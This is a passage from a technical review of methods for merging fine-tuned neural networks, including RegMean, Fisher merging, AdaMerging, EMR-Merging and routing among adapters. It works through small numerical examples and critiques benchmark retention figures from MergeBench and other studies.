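However, part of the rise in alignment comes from the measure itself. An approximation of a completely flat matrix must keep 99.75% of the matrix's directions to be within 5% of the original, so the measure counts almost any specialist's matrix as covered. Accuracy does improve, but that doesn't prove better alignment is the cause. *DC Merge* (2026) still describes how skills survive merging as underexplored.

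*Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) summarises the case for OrthoMerge, whose designers argue that ordinary merging by addition can destroy the geometric structure of the pretrained weights.

### Task vectors as stand-ins for inputs

Interference on a task depends on how much the merge changes the outputs on that task's own inputs. In one layer, if the merged weight change is Δ_m and specialist i's is Δᵢ, the error on an input x is (Δ_m − Δᵢ)x. RegMean measures this error with real inputs. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to measure it without real inputs in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*.

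Their method, WUDI-Merging, relies on how gradient descent changes a layer. For each unit, the gradient with respect to its incoming weights is a multiple of the layer's input. Every training step therefore adds some combination of the inputs to those weights, and each row of Δᵢ ends up close to a weighted sum of the inputs that specialist i trained on. WUDI-Merging uses these rows in place of the inputs and looks for the Δ_m that minimises

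Σᵢ ‖(Δ_m − Δᵢ)Δᵢᵀ‖² / ‖Δᵢ‖².

Dividing by the size of each specialist's change keeps specialists with large changes from dominating the sum.

This has the same form as the curvature-weighted average in the two-weight example, with ΔᵢᵀΔᵢ in place of the curvature. For the original two tasks, it gives the weights (1, 1), with a loss of 0.5 on each task, close to the 0.455 from joint training. It doesn't reach the joint solution because the task vectors contain no information about the small curvatures.

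A direct formula exists, but Cheng and colleagues found it sensitive to an extra constant that has to be set. WUDI-Merging instead starts from the sum of the task vectors and takes 300 optimiser steps on each layer. This took about two minutes and 3 GB of GPU memory for the smallest CLIP model. Accuracy was highest at a λ of about 1, so the result needed no further scaling. The method therefore uses gradient steps, but it needs neither task data nor validation scores for tuning λ.

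The argument assumes that fine-tuning barely changes the inputs to each layer. Cheng and colleagues checked this by comparing each layer's inputs in the base model and the specialists, and most layers had a cosine similarity above 0.6. A cosine of 0.6 is a fairly loose match, equivalent to an angle of 53°. The stand-ins still carry useful information, because replacing them with random vectors made the merge much worse. The method did less well on code, where a merge of three 13B specialists kept only 58.3% of the coding specialist's HumanEval score. Cheng and colleagues suspected a conflict between maths and code.

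Task vectors also contain no information about inputs that the base model already handled correctly. In the three-feature example, this was true of half of task A's inputs, so training on them added nothing to A's task vector. WUDI-Merging would therefore find no conflict with B's change to the second feature and would keep it in full, even though that change harms A. For the same reason, the method does not protect general abilities that none of the specialists were trained on.

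### What each method uses and throws away

| Method | What it reads | What someone has to choose | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Sum of the task vectors | λ | Nothing, but it scales everything equally |
| TIES | Size and sign of each entry | λ and the share of entries to keep | Small entries and those with the losing sign |
| DARE | Nothing about the entries, as it picks at random | p and the settings of the merge that follows | Random entries |
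| Consensus masks | Each specialist's entries and the summed change | λ, each κₜ and the number of masks required | Changes in too few masks |
| Localize-and-Stitch, data-free | Size of each entry | Share of entries to keep | All smaller entries |
| TSV-Merge | SVD of each specialist's matrices | λ and the number of components | Weaker components and the original angles between directions |
| Iso-C | SVD of the summed matrices | λ | Differences in strength |
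| Iso-CTS | SVD of the sum and of what remains of each specialist | λ and the share of common directions | Differences in strength and the weakest common directions |
| WUDI-Merging | Task vectors, as stand-ins for inputs | Learning rate and number of steps | Nothing outright, but it adjusts every entry |

Tuning λ on validation scores uses data, as does tuning any other setting in the third column. Wang and colleagues, for instance, choose each task's κₜ by accuracy on that task. When He and colleagues merged 12 language specialists, task arithmetic scored 62.6% with a standard λ of 0.4 and 67.5% with λ tuned on validation data. A fair comparison between data-free methods must therefore give each method the same access to validation examples, or none.

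## What does a merge gain from some data or some extra weights?

In a data-free merge, developers have to infer from the weights alone which changes each task depends on. With a few hundred inputs from each task, they can measure this. A pure merge also uses a single set of weights for every input, but some methods relax that restriction by storing something extra for each task.

### Fisher merging

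Training settles on one value for each weight, but that value doesn't show how far the weight could move before the model got worse. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, approximate this with a bell curve around each specialist's value, narrow for weights that matter and wide for the rest. They then choose the merged weights that are most probable under all the specialists' curves together. Fisher merging sets the widths using the Fisher information, which gives

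θⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼ.

Here θᵢⱼ is the value of weight j in specialist i, Fᵢⱼ is its Fisher information, and λᵢ sets the importance of the whole specialist.

Fisher merging uses Fisher information, the same measure EWC uses to protect old tasks. It estimates this measure on inputs from the specialist's training data, with answers sampled from the specialist's own predictions, so it needs no labels. The estimate takes about as much compute as training on those examples.

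Like EWC, Fisher merging keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. This loses no information in the original two-weight example, where each weight affects the loss independently, but it ignores how weights interact in a real network.

A linear model with two input features and one weight for each shows the effect on a merge. Every input for task A is (1, 1), every input for task B is (1, −1), and both tasks need an output of 1. Training from zero gives the specialists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The weights (1, 0) would solve both tasks, but Fisher merging returns the plain average, (0.5, 0), which outputs 0.5 on both. Fisher merging does this because both features are equally active in both tasks, so all the diagonal entries are equal.

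Matena and Raffel merged five copies of the language model BERT that other people had fine-tuned on the same task. On each of three tasks, Fisher merging beat plain averaging and did about as well as an ensemble of the five models, with a fifth of the computation needed to run it. Fisher merging has done less well at combining different skills. It scored relatively low in most settings in the MergeBench tests of language models, and He and colleagues suspected that the diagonal approximation was the reason.

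### RegMean

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, avoid the diagonal approximation by merging one layer at a time. Let the rows of Xᵢ be the inputs that a layer receives in specialist i, and let Wᵢ be that specialist's weights. The merged layer W should produce the same outputs as each specialist on that specialist's inputs, so RegMean minimises

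Σᵢ ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives

Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢ(W − Wᵢ) = 0.

Writing Gᵢ for XᵢᵀXᵢ and solving for W gives

W = (Σᵢ Gᵢ)⁻¹ Σᵢ GᵢWᵢ.

The formula is the curvature-weighted merge again, with Gᵢ in place of the curvature. Each entry of Gᵢ measures how strongly two input features are active together. In the linear example, G_A has 1 in all four entries, while G_B has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so their sum has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. G_AW_A is (1, 1) and G_BW_B is (1, −1), which add to (2, 0). The merged weights are therefore W = (1, 0), which solves both tasks.

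Jin and colleagues found that the exact formula produced broken models with some architectures, so they multiplied the off-diagonal entries of each Gᵢ by a constant α, usually 0.9. In the example, this lowers the output on both tasks from 1 to 0.95. For T5 models they used 0.1, which would lower the output to 0.55, hardly better than Fisher merging.

The owner of private data can compute the matrices Gᵢ and release them with the weights, so the person merging never sees the data. One model's matrices together take up about as much space as the model.

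### When does interference vanish?

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, prove three limiting cases of RegMean's formula:

- If every specialist's inputs have the same G, the merged layer is the average of the specialists.
- If one specialist has a much larger weight in the sum than the others, the merged layer approaches that specialist.
- If different specialists' inputs lie in perpendicular directions, the merged layer reproduces every specialist exactly on its own inputs. This holds only without the off-diagonal scaling.

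The linear example is perpendicular in this sense because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Interference within a layer can therefore arise only along input directions that the tasks share, and only if the specialists give different outputs there.

Task arithmetic differs from RegMean on shared inputs because it applies every specialist's change to every input. Suppose two specialists have each learned to raise the output by 1 on the same input. Adding both changes in full raises it by 2, while RegMean raises it by 1, as each specialist does. If only one specialist has learned the change, RegMean raises the output by 0.5, halfway between the two specialists, while task arithmetic raises it by the full 1.

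### The inputs that merged layers receive

Even if each layer could match its specialists exactly, the merged network might not match them. RegMean measures a layer's inputs in the specialist, but in the merged model that layer receives the outputs of other merged layers.

Suppose a specialist's first layer outputs 1 for some input and its second layer doubles this to 2. If the merged first layer outputs only 0.8, doubling it gives 1.6. Merging the layers in order and measuring each layer's inputs in the partly merged model could reduce this error, but the methods that do this compute the target by applying the specialist's weights to the new inputs. The target is then also 1.6 instead of 2, so the error remains.

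Eliasof proposes keeping the specialist's real output as the target. If X̃ᵢ contains the inputs that the layer receives in the merged model, the equation becomes

(Σᵢ X̃ᵢᵀX̃ᵢ) W = Σᵢ X̃ᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ.

With only this specialist to match, the second layer now multiplies by 2.5 and restores the output to 2. Eliasof's method, CrossMean, makes a more cautious correction by averaging the targets from three networks: the merged one, the specialist and the midpoint between them. In the example, this gives 1.8.

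CrossMean beat RegMean on eight image tasks with each of the five vision models that Eliasof tested. When the merge included every linear layer, CrossMean also beat the method that measures the inputs again, which had improved on RegMean by a fraction of a percent to several percent, depending on the tasks.

### Merging two reasoning models

Reasoning models write long answers, so most of the text their layers process is their own. Yang, Fan and colleagues therefore applied RegMean's formula to text written by the specialists. Their method is named after on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own text to match its specialists. For a single linear layer, matching the specialists' outputs is a least-squares problem, which can be solved without gradient steps.

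They started with Olmo 3 7B, an openly released base model, and two specialists that its developers had trained from it with RL, one on maths and one on code. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each specialist answered 256 training problems from its own domain once, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer.
2. They kept 175 maths answers that were correct, finished and free of repetition loops, and 92 code answers that passed every test.
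3. Each specialist read its own kept answers in a forward pass, while the program recorded G for each layer. They divided each matrix by the number of tokens so that long answers in one domain wouldn't give it more influence.
4. They solved RegMean's formula for each linear layer, with α = 0.9 and equal weights for the two specialists. For the embeddings and a few other small parts, they added the task vectors.

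The whole process took about 10 GPU-hours. The table gives accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base model | Maths specialist | Code specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.4 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| AIME24 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME25 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| HMMT25 | 8.3 | 30.8 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
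| HumanEval+ (code) | 45.7 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 44.2 | 62.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| Mean | 31.6 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 |

The merged model has a higher mean than either specialist, but each specialist's mean includes tests from the other's domain, which makes it easier to beat. Using the maths specialist for maths and the code specialist for code would give a mean of 62.8. The merged model retains, on average, 96% of the score that each specialist gets in its own domain.

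It falls furthest behind on two maths competitions, AIME25 and HMMT25. Each has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled four answers per problem, so a difference of a few points could be noise.

### Repetition loops

Of the maths specialist's 256 answers, 19 fell into a repeating loop and ran to the length limit. They made up 7% of the answers but about 23% of the tokens. The layer inputs inside a loop are nearly periodic, so these tokens concentrate G on a few directions. The merged layers then match the maths specialist closely in those directions and lean towards the code specialist elsewhere.

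When Yang, Fan and colleagues used all the answers, the merged model scored 34.2 on AIME25, the same as adding the two task vectors in full. Removing the loops raised the score to 40.0, and removing incorrect answers as well did not change it. The final model in the table, for which they also removed code answers that failed their tests, scored 38.3.

This is suggestive, but the test is small, and the 95% interval for the gain from using only correct, loop-free maths answers runs from −1.7 to +13.3 points. The loops did no visible harm on easier problems, and the model built from all the answers slightly beat the maths specialist on MATH-500.

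The loops also barely showed up in a token-by-token comparison. On the maths specialist's own correct solutions, the model built from all the answers agreed with the specialist's most likely next token 98.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for task arithmetic, yet both scored 34.2 on AIME25. A long solution may depend on a few crucial steps, which have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

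Other changes to the data helped less or had a drawback. Two versions in which a merged model wrote the answers itself, as a student does in on-policy distillation, scored 35.0 and 37.5 on AIME25. Giving maths three times the weight of code raised the score from 34.2 to 38.3, but it also increased the share of the code specialist's change that the merged layers failed to reproduce, from 9.3% to 17.4%.

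Yang, Fan and colleagues also compared the final model with task arithmetic on three other benchmarks. Task arithmetic scored higher on MATH-500 (92.0 to 90.8) and MBPP+ (69.3 to 67.5), while the final model scored higher on HumanEval+ (84.1 to 81.7). These specialists therefore merge well by simple addition, and the main evidence for using data here is the AIME25 result.

### Number formats

The Olmo developers released the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant bits of each number. RL had typically moved a weight by about one step, the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. The merged changes are just as small but usually fall between representable values, so rounding distorts them. The rounded update had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the intended one.

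Yang, Fan and colleagues therefore stored the merged model in 32-bit numbers and tested it in float16, which keeps three more significant bits than bfloat16. But they tested the specialists in bfloat16. The maths specialist scored 39.2 on AIME25 in float16, compared with 43.3 in bfloat16, so the merged model trails it by about one point when both use float16. The specialist's drop could be noise too, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 10.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

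### AdaMerging

Fisher merging and RegMean use data to measure what matters in each specialist. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, instead use it to tune merge coefficients, without labels. They look for coefficients that make the merged model's predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33.

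The method merges the specialists, runs a batch of unlabelled test images from each task through the merged model, uses gradients to adjust the coefficients, and repeats with the new coefficients. On eight image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, task arithmetic scored 69.1%. Using one coefficient per task raised this to 71.1%, and using a separate coefficient for each layer of each task vector raised it to 80.1%. The coefficients were generally smaller in the early layers, perhaps because those layers contain general features that all the tasks share.

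Entropy is a reasonable guide to accuracy here because its rank correlation with the loss was 0.87 across the eight tasks. But a model can be confident and wrong. In another test, Yang, Wang and colleagues merged four specialists and added noise to the images. AdaMerging raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 62.8%, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 49.1% to 30.8%.

Fitting coefficients by gradient descent is a much milder form of training than fine-tuning. The survey *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) classes AdaMerging with methods that combine weights, because its coefficients only rescale changes that the specialists had already learned. But AdaMerging fits these coefficients on inputs from the test set, which gives it an advantage over methods that never see those inputs. Yang, Wang and colleagues report significant gains with as little as 0.1% of the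 test inputs.

*EMR-Merging* (2024) compares these methods on the same specialists. The last column uses a different base model and 30 image tasks, ranging from food to plant diseases. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Smallest CLIP, 8 tasks | Largest CLIP, 8 tasks | 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 79.6 | 42.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 84.5 | 48.9 |
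| TIES | 73.6 | 86.0 | 37.5 |
| Fisher merging | 68.3 | 82.2 | – |
| RegMean | 71.8 | 83.7 | 68.1 |
| AdaMerging | 80.1 | 90.8 | 60.3 |
| Joint training | 88.9 | 93.5 | – |
| Specialists | 90.5 | 94.2 | 93.0 |

With eight tasks, Fisher merging and RegMean do no better than TIES, which uses data only to tune its settings. With 30 tasks, RegMean scores far higher than the methods that use only the weights, and also beats AdaMerging. AdaMerging's average includes some failures, such as 0.4% accuracy on car models, where task arithmetic scored 9.3%. Even RegMean is 25 points below the specialists.

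The benefit may depend on the size of the language model. He et al. found RegMean competitive on models with 2–3 billion weights but less so at 8–9 billion. They suggest that larger models already have broadly useful internal representations, which leaves less to gain from matching activations.

### A mask for each task

EMR-Merging instead stores a mask and a single number for each task, along with one task vector that all tasks share. To build the shared vector, it elects a sign for each weight as TIES does and takes the largest change with that sign. Each task's mask removes the shared change wherever its sign doesn't match that of the specialist's change. The remaining changes are then multiplied by the task's number so that their total size matches the specialist's.

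With the three specialists and four weights from the TIES example, the shared vector is (0.9, −0.3, 0.8, 0.6). Specialist 3 had changed its weights by (0.7, 0.1, 0, −0.9), so its mask keeps only the first entry of the shared vector. TIES moved weight 4 in the wrong direction for this task. The mask returns that weight to the base model's value, but the specialist's change of −0.9, its largest, is still missing. Rescaling also overshoots on the first weight, changing it by 1.7, the total size of the specialist's changes across all four weights, instead of 0.7.

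The approximation works well in real networks, which have many more weights. Accuracy on eight tasks was 88.7% with the smallest CLIP model and 93.7% with the largest, about the same as joint training. With 30 tasks it was 89.5%. The method uses no data and has no settings to tune. Results were more mixed for the small language model RoBERTa. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the merged model scored 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the specialist.

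Each mask takes one bit per weight, or 1/32 of a model with 32-bit weights. The method must also store the base model and the shared vector separately, because it masks the vector before adding it to the base model. Eight tasks therefore need the storage of about 2.25 models, and 30 tasks need about 2.9. Someone also has to know which task an input belongs to, so that they can choose the right mask before processing it.

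### New weights for each input

Twin-Merging chooses the weights automatically. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Twin-Merging*, first merge the specialists by task arithmetic into a shared model, θ_s. For each specialist, they then compute what the merge failed to preserve, vₜ = θₜ − θ_s, and compress it by keeping only the strongest components of its SVD. A small network called a router reads the shared model's representation of the input x and gives each task a weight wₜ(x), with the weights adding up to 1. The model for that input is

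θ(x) = θ_s + Σₜ wₜ(x)vₜ.

If the router gives all its weight to one task and the vectors are uncompressed, the merged model is exactly that task's specialist. Retention should therefore be high as long as the router works and the compression is mild. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa, Twin-Merging kept 96.1% of the specialists' performance, compared with 67.8% for the shared model alone. It still kept 86.0% when each matrix was compressed to a single component.

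On the eight image tasks, Twin-Merging kept 95.3% and used 5.0 GB of GPU memory, compared with 3.6 GB for a single model and 28.8 GB for all the specialists. Lu and colleagues measured 47 minutes for Twin-Merging, 22 for task arithmetic and 186 for AdaMerging.

The user doesn't have to name the task, but the router needs training examples from every task. For four tasks on Qwen-14B, training the router took about three minutes, and processing 1,000 inputs took 275 seconds instead of 236. The model reached 102.4% of its specialists' score, but the base model had already scored 91.1%, so those tasks left little room for improvement.

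### Routing among adapters

Keeping every specialist takes much less storage if each one is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA freezes the base model and learns the change to each weight matrix as a product AB of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the full matrix. A system can store one base model and many adapters, and choose or combine adapters for each input or each token.

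The router doesn't necessarily need training. Arrow, for example, takes the SVD of each adapter's change to the model's weights and keeps the input direction v to which the adapter responds most strongly. For a token with internal representation h, Arrow scores each adapter as |v·h| and turns the scores into mixing weights with a softmax. If two adapters score 3 and 1, their mixing weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

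*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using 10 adapters, each trained on a cluster of related tasks. Routing gave the lowest average loss over 256 tasks, followed by ensembling and then merging, when each was tested without specifying the task to the model. The best router learned its weights from data for all the tasks and had the most parameters to fit of any option. Picking the matching adapter for a known task still gave a lower loss than all three methods.

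Part of merging's disadvantage may come from how the study merged the adapters. It averaged the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters, the product of the averages is

¼(A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂),

and its two middle terms combine halves of different adapters, which nobody trained to work together.

According to *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), LoraHub searches for one fixed combination of adapters per task, so someone has to identify the task first. Another method retrieves the adapters that best match each input, but it needs labelled training data for every task.

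### Why the scores are not like for like

A single merged model has only one set of weights and no information about which specialist to use. Methods with extra weights avoid much of the interference by switching off or down-weighting the changes made for other tasks. Cai, Gu and colleagues don't count systems that select a source model for each query as model fusion, because such systems still need the source models when they run.

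*EMR-Merging* tests its shared vector with and without the masks and rescaling it stores for each task. Used alone as a single merged model, the shared vector scored 59.3% on the eight image tasks, below the plain average's 65.8%. Adding the masks raised the score to 86.8%, and rescaling raised it to 88.7%. The method's advantage therefore comes from the information it stores for each task.

Even tests of automatic routing can reveal the task to the model. Image specialists often have separate output layers, each limited to its own task's classes. Crisostomi argues that a test shouldn't give a routed model the correct output layer, since anyone who knew the task could use the right specialist. For a fairer comparison, Crisostomi had two existing routing methods choose the output layer by a majority vote over the routing decisions in each layer.

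If the task is known and storage is unlimited, keeping the separate specialists gives 100% retention with no interference. Methods with extra weights are useful when storage is limited or the task is unknown. Their natural baselines are compressed specialists and adapters with a router, given the same storage and the same information about the task.

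## How much of each specialist's performance survives a merge?

In MergeBench, the broadest test of this question on language models, merged models keep from 57% to more than 100% of the specialists' performance, depending on the base model and the merging method. Two other large studies find that results improve as more models are merged, but they compare the merged model with the base model or average its loss over many tasks, so they don't show how much of each specialist's performance survives.

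### Image classification with 8, 14 and 20 tasks

Researchers often test merging on three suites of image-classification tasks built around CLIP, as Crisostomi does with TSV-Merge. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic kept roughly 77–89% of the specialists' accuracy on the eight-task suite, depending on model size.

Newer methods do better, especially if they can train on a few examples. The survey by Cai and colleagues compares two such methods under matched 16-shot settings, meaning that both had the same small sets of examples. ProDistill matches the specialists layer by layer, while SAMerging matches their outputs. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

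| CLIP model | Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | ProDistill | 81.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Smallest | SAMerging | 83.8 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Largest | ProDistill | 87.2 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| Largest | SAMerging | 91.2 | 89.1 | 85.8 |

SAMerging's accuracy falls 5–6 points on both models when the number of tasks rises from 8 to 20, and its lead over ProDistill disappears. But accuracy alone doesn't show how much of each specialist's performance survives, because the added tasks may be easier or harder than the original eight. Easier tasks may be why ProDistill scores higher on 14 tasks than on 8 with the largest model.

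If the specialists for the eight tasks were about as accurate as those in *EMR-Merging*, SAMerging retained about 93% of their accuracy with the smallest model and 97% with the largest. On the same assumption, it kept about 84% and 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added to the base models.

Merging methods that don't train on examples can lose much more accuracy. On the 30 tasks in *EMR-Merging*, which used a different base model, task arithmetic reached about half of the specialists' accuracy, and TIES reached less than that.

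### Five skills in one language model

He et al. built MergeBench because most earlier tests used small models and narrow tasks such as judging sentiment. They started from Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion weights and Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of these eight models for instruction following, maths, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, which gave 40 specialists. The training sets ranged from about 6,000 multilingual examples to 591,000 maths problems. They trained all the specialists with SFT, and the larger maths specialists also with RL.

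They then merged the five specialists of each base model with eight methods, one of them in two versions. The table gives retention in percent for five of these:

| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | Localize-and-Stitch, data-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
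| Gemma 2 9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 88.2 | 105.0 |

Averaged over the eight base models, the version of Localize-and-Stitch that uses training data did best, at 89.7%, just ahead of the data-free version at 89.1%. Task arithmetic reached 87.2%. Fisher merging and DARE, at 83.0% and 83.1%, did no better than plain averaging.

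He and colleagues conclude that, for pretrained models, merging retains up to about 80% of specialist performance at 2–3 billion weights and consistently over 90% at 8–9 billion. The second figure is overstated. On Llama 3.1 8B, only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch passed 90%, and the other methods retained between 78.7% and 84.8%.

They also conclude that larger models merge better, because small ones have less room for several tasks. That mostly holds for the pretrained models, but among the instruction-tuned Llama models, every method retained less performance at 8 billion weights than at 3 billion. They also fine-tuned the larger models with a learning rate five times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

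Instruction tuning made a bigger difference than size. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the plain average's retention from 57.0% to 94.4%. He and colleagues suggest that a longer shared training history leaves the specialists closer together. Some of the improvement probably also comes from the instruction-tuned model's ability to do more of the five tasks before any fine-tuning, which gives its retention a higher starting point.

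### What the average hides

The results for each domain are much less even. These are the scores of models merged from the Llama 3.1 8B specialists:

| Domain | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | Localize-and-Stitch, data-free | Localize-and-Stitch, with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.3 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 18.1 | 37.3 |
| Maths | 50.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 52.9 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
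| Multilingual | 54.0 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Coding | 49.6 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Safety | 71.0 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 67.8 | 79.3 | 63.7 |

The merging method hardly affects coding and multilingual scores, but it does affect instruction following. The plain average retains 81.1% of the specialists' performance overall, yet it scores 8.3 on instruction following, less than a quarter of what the best merge achieves with the same specialists. Task arithmetic adds more of the task vectors, which raises the instruction-following score to 31.2 but lowers the safety and multilingual scores below those of the plain average.

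MergeBench's retention calculation may make these losses look smaller. Its stated formula averages the ratios for the separate tasks, but the published figures appear to be the merged model's mean score divided by the specialists' mean score. For Llama 3.1 8B, dividing a merged model's mean score by its published retention gives about 57.5 for every method, and the result is similarly constant for each of the other base models.

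The two calculations can differ a lot. Suppose two specialists score 40 and 90, and the merged model scores 10 and 90 on the same tasks. The average of the two retention ratios is 62.5%, but the ratio of the mean scores is 77%. The ratio of the means gives less weight to failures in low-scoring domains, and instruction following had the lowest scores here. Cai and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks report retention for each capability and the drop on the worst task, which would avoid this problem.

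### Base retention and joint training

In MergeBench, the larger pretrained models kept more of their specialists' skills but lost more of their general ability. The 2B and 3B models kept 85–100% of the base model's general ability, depending on the method, while the 8B and 9B models kept only 60–82%. The larger models' higher learning rate may explain this, since a higher rate tends to move the weights further from the base model.

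Methods that preserved more of the new skills often lost more of the old ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, task arithmetic had higher retention of the new skills than plain averaging (72.9% compared with 57.0%) but lower base retention (88.4% compared with 97.3%). Across all eight base models, TIES had the highest average base retention at 91.7%, followed by plain averaging at 91.0%.

He and colleagues attribute base retention to small merge coefficients and to keeping only some of the weight changes. The evidence that keeping fewer changes helps is mixed. The version of Localize-and-Stitch that uses training data also limits how many weights change, but its average base retention was 87.8%, slightly below that of task arithmetic.

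He and colleagues also trained models jointly on all five domains. These models generally did better on those domains than the merged ones, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict and the data could form a balanced mix, but they often lost more general ability. The researchers suggest that joint training overfits and overwrites useful features of the base model, while a small merge coefficient limits how far the weights can move.

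Merging didn't save much training, because fine-tuning five specialists takes about as much compute as training one joint model. The case for merging seems clearer when data is scarce or unbalanced, because it is then hard to find a good data mix for joint training.

### The cost of tuning

Some of the methods in MergeBench also took a long time to tune. Task arithmetic needed 10 trial merges to choose λ. TIES and DARE needed 30 each, because they have a second setting to tune, which is how many changes to keep, and they took the longest overall. The plain average needed no tuning. Neither did Fisher merging or Localize-and-Stitch with training data, but both used about as much memory as full fine-tuning.

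Most of the tests had no separate validation questions, so He and colleagues tuned on substitutes, such as science and technology questions in place of maths problems. The best setting for the substitute may not be the best for the real test, so better validation data might have raised some scores. Settings recommended for smaller models also didn't always work well for larger ones. RegMean often did poorly with its usual α of 0.9, and Localize-and-Stitch had to keep more than 10% of the changes.

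They recommend the plain average for someone starting out. They suggest task arithmetic or data-free Localize-and-Stitch for those who have validation data, and RegMean or the full version of Localize-and-Stitch for those who have the original training data.

### Merging whatever is available

The specialists in MergeBench had clearly separate tasks, but models on sharing platforms often overlap or conflict. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested whether merging a collection of such models improves the base model's general ability.

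They used instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For each model, they took twelve fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face, including a theorem prover, an Italian-language model and several models edited to stop refusing requests. They merged random groups of 2 to 12, with 15 groups for each size below 12, and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

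A single fine-tuned model was on average 1.11 points worse than its base model, and only a quarter of them beat it. The table gives the average change from the base model, in percentage points, for merges of different sizes:

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
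| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more models beat its base model, but the gains were small. Merging all twelve models improved scores by 0.74 to 0.89 points on three of the base models and by 1.56 on Llama 3.1 8B. Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker directions of the merged weight change, seriously reduced performance in small merges and improved it only slightly in large ones.

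Hitit and colleagues' "task arithmetic" merge was a plain average, because the software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number and λ was set to 1. The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, and the average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each of them (1/√12). The merged models therefore stayed close to the base model, and varying λ between 0.1 and 1.9 made little difference. When Hitit and colleagues added the task vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

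Model Stock stays even closer. It moves from the base model towards the average by a fraction

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ),

where θ is the typical angle between the n task vectors. If they are orthogonal, cos θ is zero and the merged model is just the base model. Model Stock's designers intended it for several runs on the same task, so this isn't a setting where anyone should expect it to do well.

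TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights several times further, and their losses grew with the number of models. Hitit and colleagues argue that these methods assume each specialist has coherent directions of its own, which a random collection may not have. But they fixed λ at 1 for both methods, and a smaller λ would have kept the merges closer to the base model. The losses could therefore have come from a bad choice of direction, too large a step, or both.

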